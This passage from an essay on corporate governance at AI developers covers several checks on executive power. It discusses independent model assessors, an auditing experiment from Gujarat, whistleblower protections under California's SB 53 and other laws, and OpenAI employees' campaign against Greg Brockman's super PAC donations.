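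If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, Apollo can't publish the claim unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers could therefore learn that information is missing without learning what it is.

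The usual objection to such arrangements is that an auditor who displeases the client may lose the next contract. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. For some factories, chosen at random, the researchers also assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories began to pollute less.

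AI assessors may care more about their reputation for honesty than the auditors in Gujarat did. Goodfire reportedly turned down a purchase by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests it isn't desperate to please developers. But judging whether a model is trustworthy leaves much more room to favour a client than measuring smoke against a legal limit. Few organisations can do the work, so assigning them at random would be difficult. A developer could more easily let its board's safety committee choose the assessors, set their scope and receive their full reports, which would give the chief executive less say over who does the checking.

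### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets some employees raise safety concerns without going through the chief executive. It protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

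Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. A complaint about a chief executive can therefore reach the board without going through that executive. If employees sue over retaliation and show that their report contributed to the punishment, the law requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

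The dismissals at OpenAI illustrate gaps in these protections. Korbak, who blames his dismissal on how he communicated with METR, said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him and that a guard then walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of policy violations, and did not link the firings to METR. Even if Korbak is right, SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators or journalists. His earlier internal warning that METR would get too little access may not be protected either, because poor access for an evaluator isn't obviously a specific danger to the public.

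Federal protection is patchier. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover reports about AI security flaws and violations, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so Anthropic's listing gave its staff some extra protection. They can invoke that law if they believe the company misled investors about a safety test, but not if they think a model is dangerous and the company described it honestly in its prospectus.

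The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Unlike SB 53, the directive can protect people who go public when the authorities fail to respond properly or the danger is imminent. But it works through the laws of EU countries, so it may do little for a researcher in San Francisco.

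Nobody outside the authorities can yet tell how much people use the Californian law. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of whistleblowers' reports.

### How staff opposed Brockman's donations

The best-documented case of employees changing a leader's mind concerns politics. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports politicians friendly to AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. A super PAC is an American political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group says it supports federal rules and opposes policies that would stifle innovation. Brockman and his wife, Anna, pledged $50 million to the wider effort. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its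 Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting* reported that, according to federal records, each had given $12.5 million in 2025. Employees could therefore learn about the donations from public sources, without anyone at OpenAI telling them.

In May 2026, OpenAI staff confronted Chris Lehane, who ran global affairs, and pressed the company to clarify its links to Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that one employee described the meeting as tense. Employees had also complained about OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks, the company dropped that support and endorsed a much stronger bill. The timing alone can't establish that the complaints caused the change, but if they did, it was arguably a bigger concession than any Brockman later made.

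*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on June 1, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a public statement. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had given nothing to any super PAC and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It also said that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for it. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, was pleased that staff could now show it to congressional aides.

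Transformer reported that the statement left out Lehane's advice on setting up the group. It also left out a claim by Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, an affiliate that Leading the Future funds. Leamer had named OpenAI as one of his four funders and said that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that it and its affiliates had never received money from OpenAI and that its two leaders made all the decisions. OpenAI said that Lehane had given advice at the start but was no longer involved, and that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leamer may have used the company's name for its president's money. That would fit OpenAI's account, but employees had worried that people would confuse the two in this way.

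The statement didn't end the dispute. In July, it emerged that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival group that backs candidates who favour tighter safety rules. *WIRED* broke the story, which Fearn (2026) then reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. Research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe gave $200,000, while Wolfe and two other researchers, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele, gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe said that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

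The employees could not realistically outspend their president. By the end of June, Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised $75.8 million, about 100 times as much as Guardrails Alliance. The employees' donations mattered more because they showed publicly that some of OpenAI's own safety researchers opposed Brockman's politics. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, took the donations as a sign that staff felt free to oppose their leaders. By mid-July, Altman had not responded publicly.

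On October 2, Semafor published Lovely's account, drawing on internal Slack messages. Employees had warned managers that the super PAC was hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic, according to a summary in Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026). Brockman announced that he would not pay the remaining $25 million and said he regretted that the group's activities had reflected badly on the company.

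Staff pressure very probably contributed to this reversal, but other motives are plausible. OpenAI had come to support several state safety laws that Andreessen Horowitz's allies opposed, and a company preparing to list its shares had reason to avoid an embarrassing political fight. The group also kept the first $25 million. The case is limited evidence about executive power because, on OpenAI's account, the donations were personal, so Brockman gave up a private plan rather than a company decision. He also wasn't the chief executive, and the reversal didn't require anyone to delay a model.

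### When employees lose their leverage

Brockman's critics had an argument that suited OpenAI's shareholders, since losing researchers to Anthropic would hurt the company. Delaying a profitable model, by contrast, could hurt shareholders, including employees who want the delay. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), so an employee with 25,000 shares had about $2.2 million. If a six-month delay cut the price by 10%, that employee would lose about $220,000. Cerón Uribe gave nearly twice that amount in political donations, at least $428,000 by Fearn's count, but he is unlikely to be typical.

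Employees' power over a chief executive also depends on how many are willing to leave. In 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned. In 2026, according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, about 9% of the roughly 4,500 who worked there that March. The signers didn't threaten to resign, so probably fewer than 9% would leave to force a pause. A company can survive losing 9% of its staff much more easily than losing 90%, and firing three people doesn't threaten it at all.

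AI may weaken staff further as it takes over more of their work. If a developer needed only a few dozen engineers, its chief executive would have fewer people to persuade and could choose them for loyalty. Staff might keep some leverage if the company's rules required a named safety engineer to sign off on each release, because the company would need that person's consent even when it no longer needed their code. The board would have to appoint the engineer, since otherwise the chief executive could replace anyone who refused to sign.
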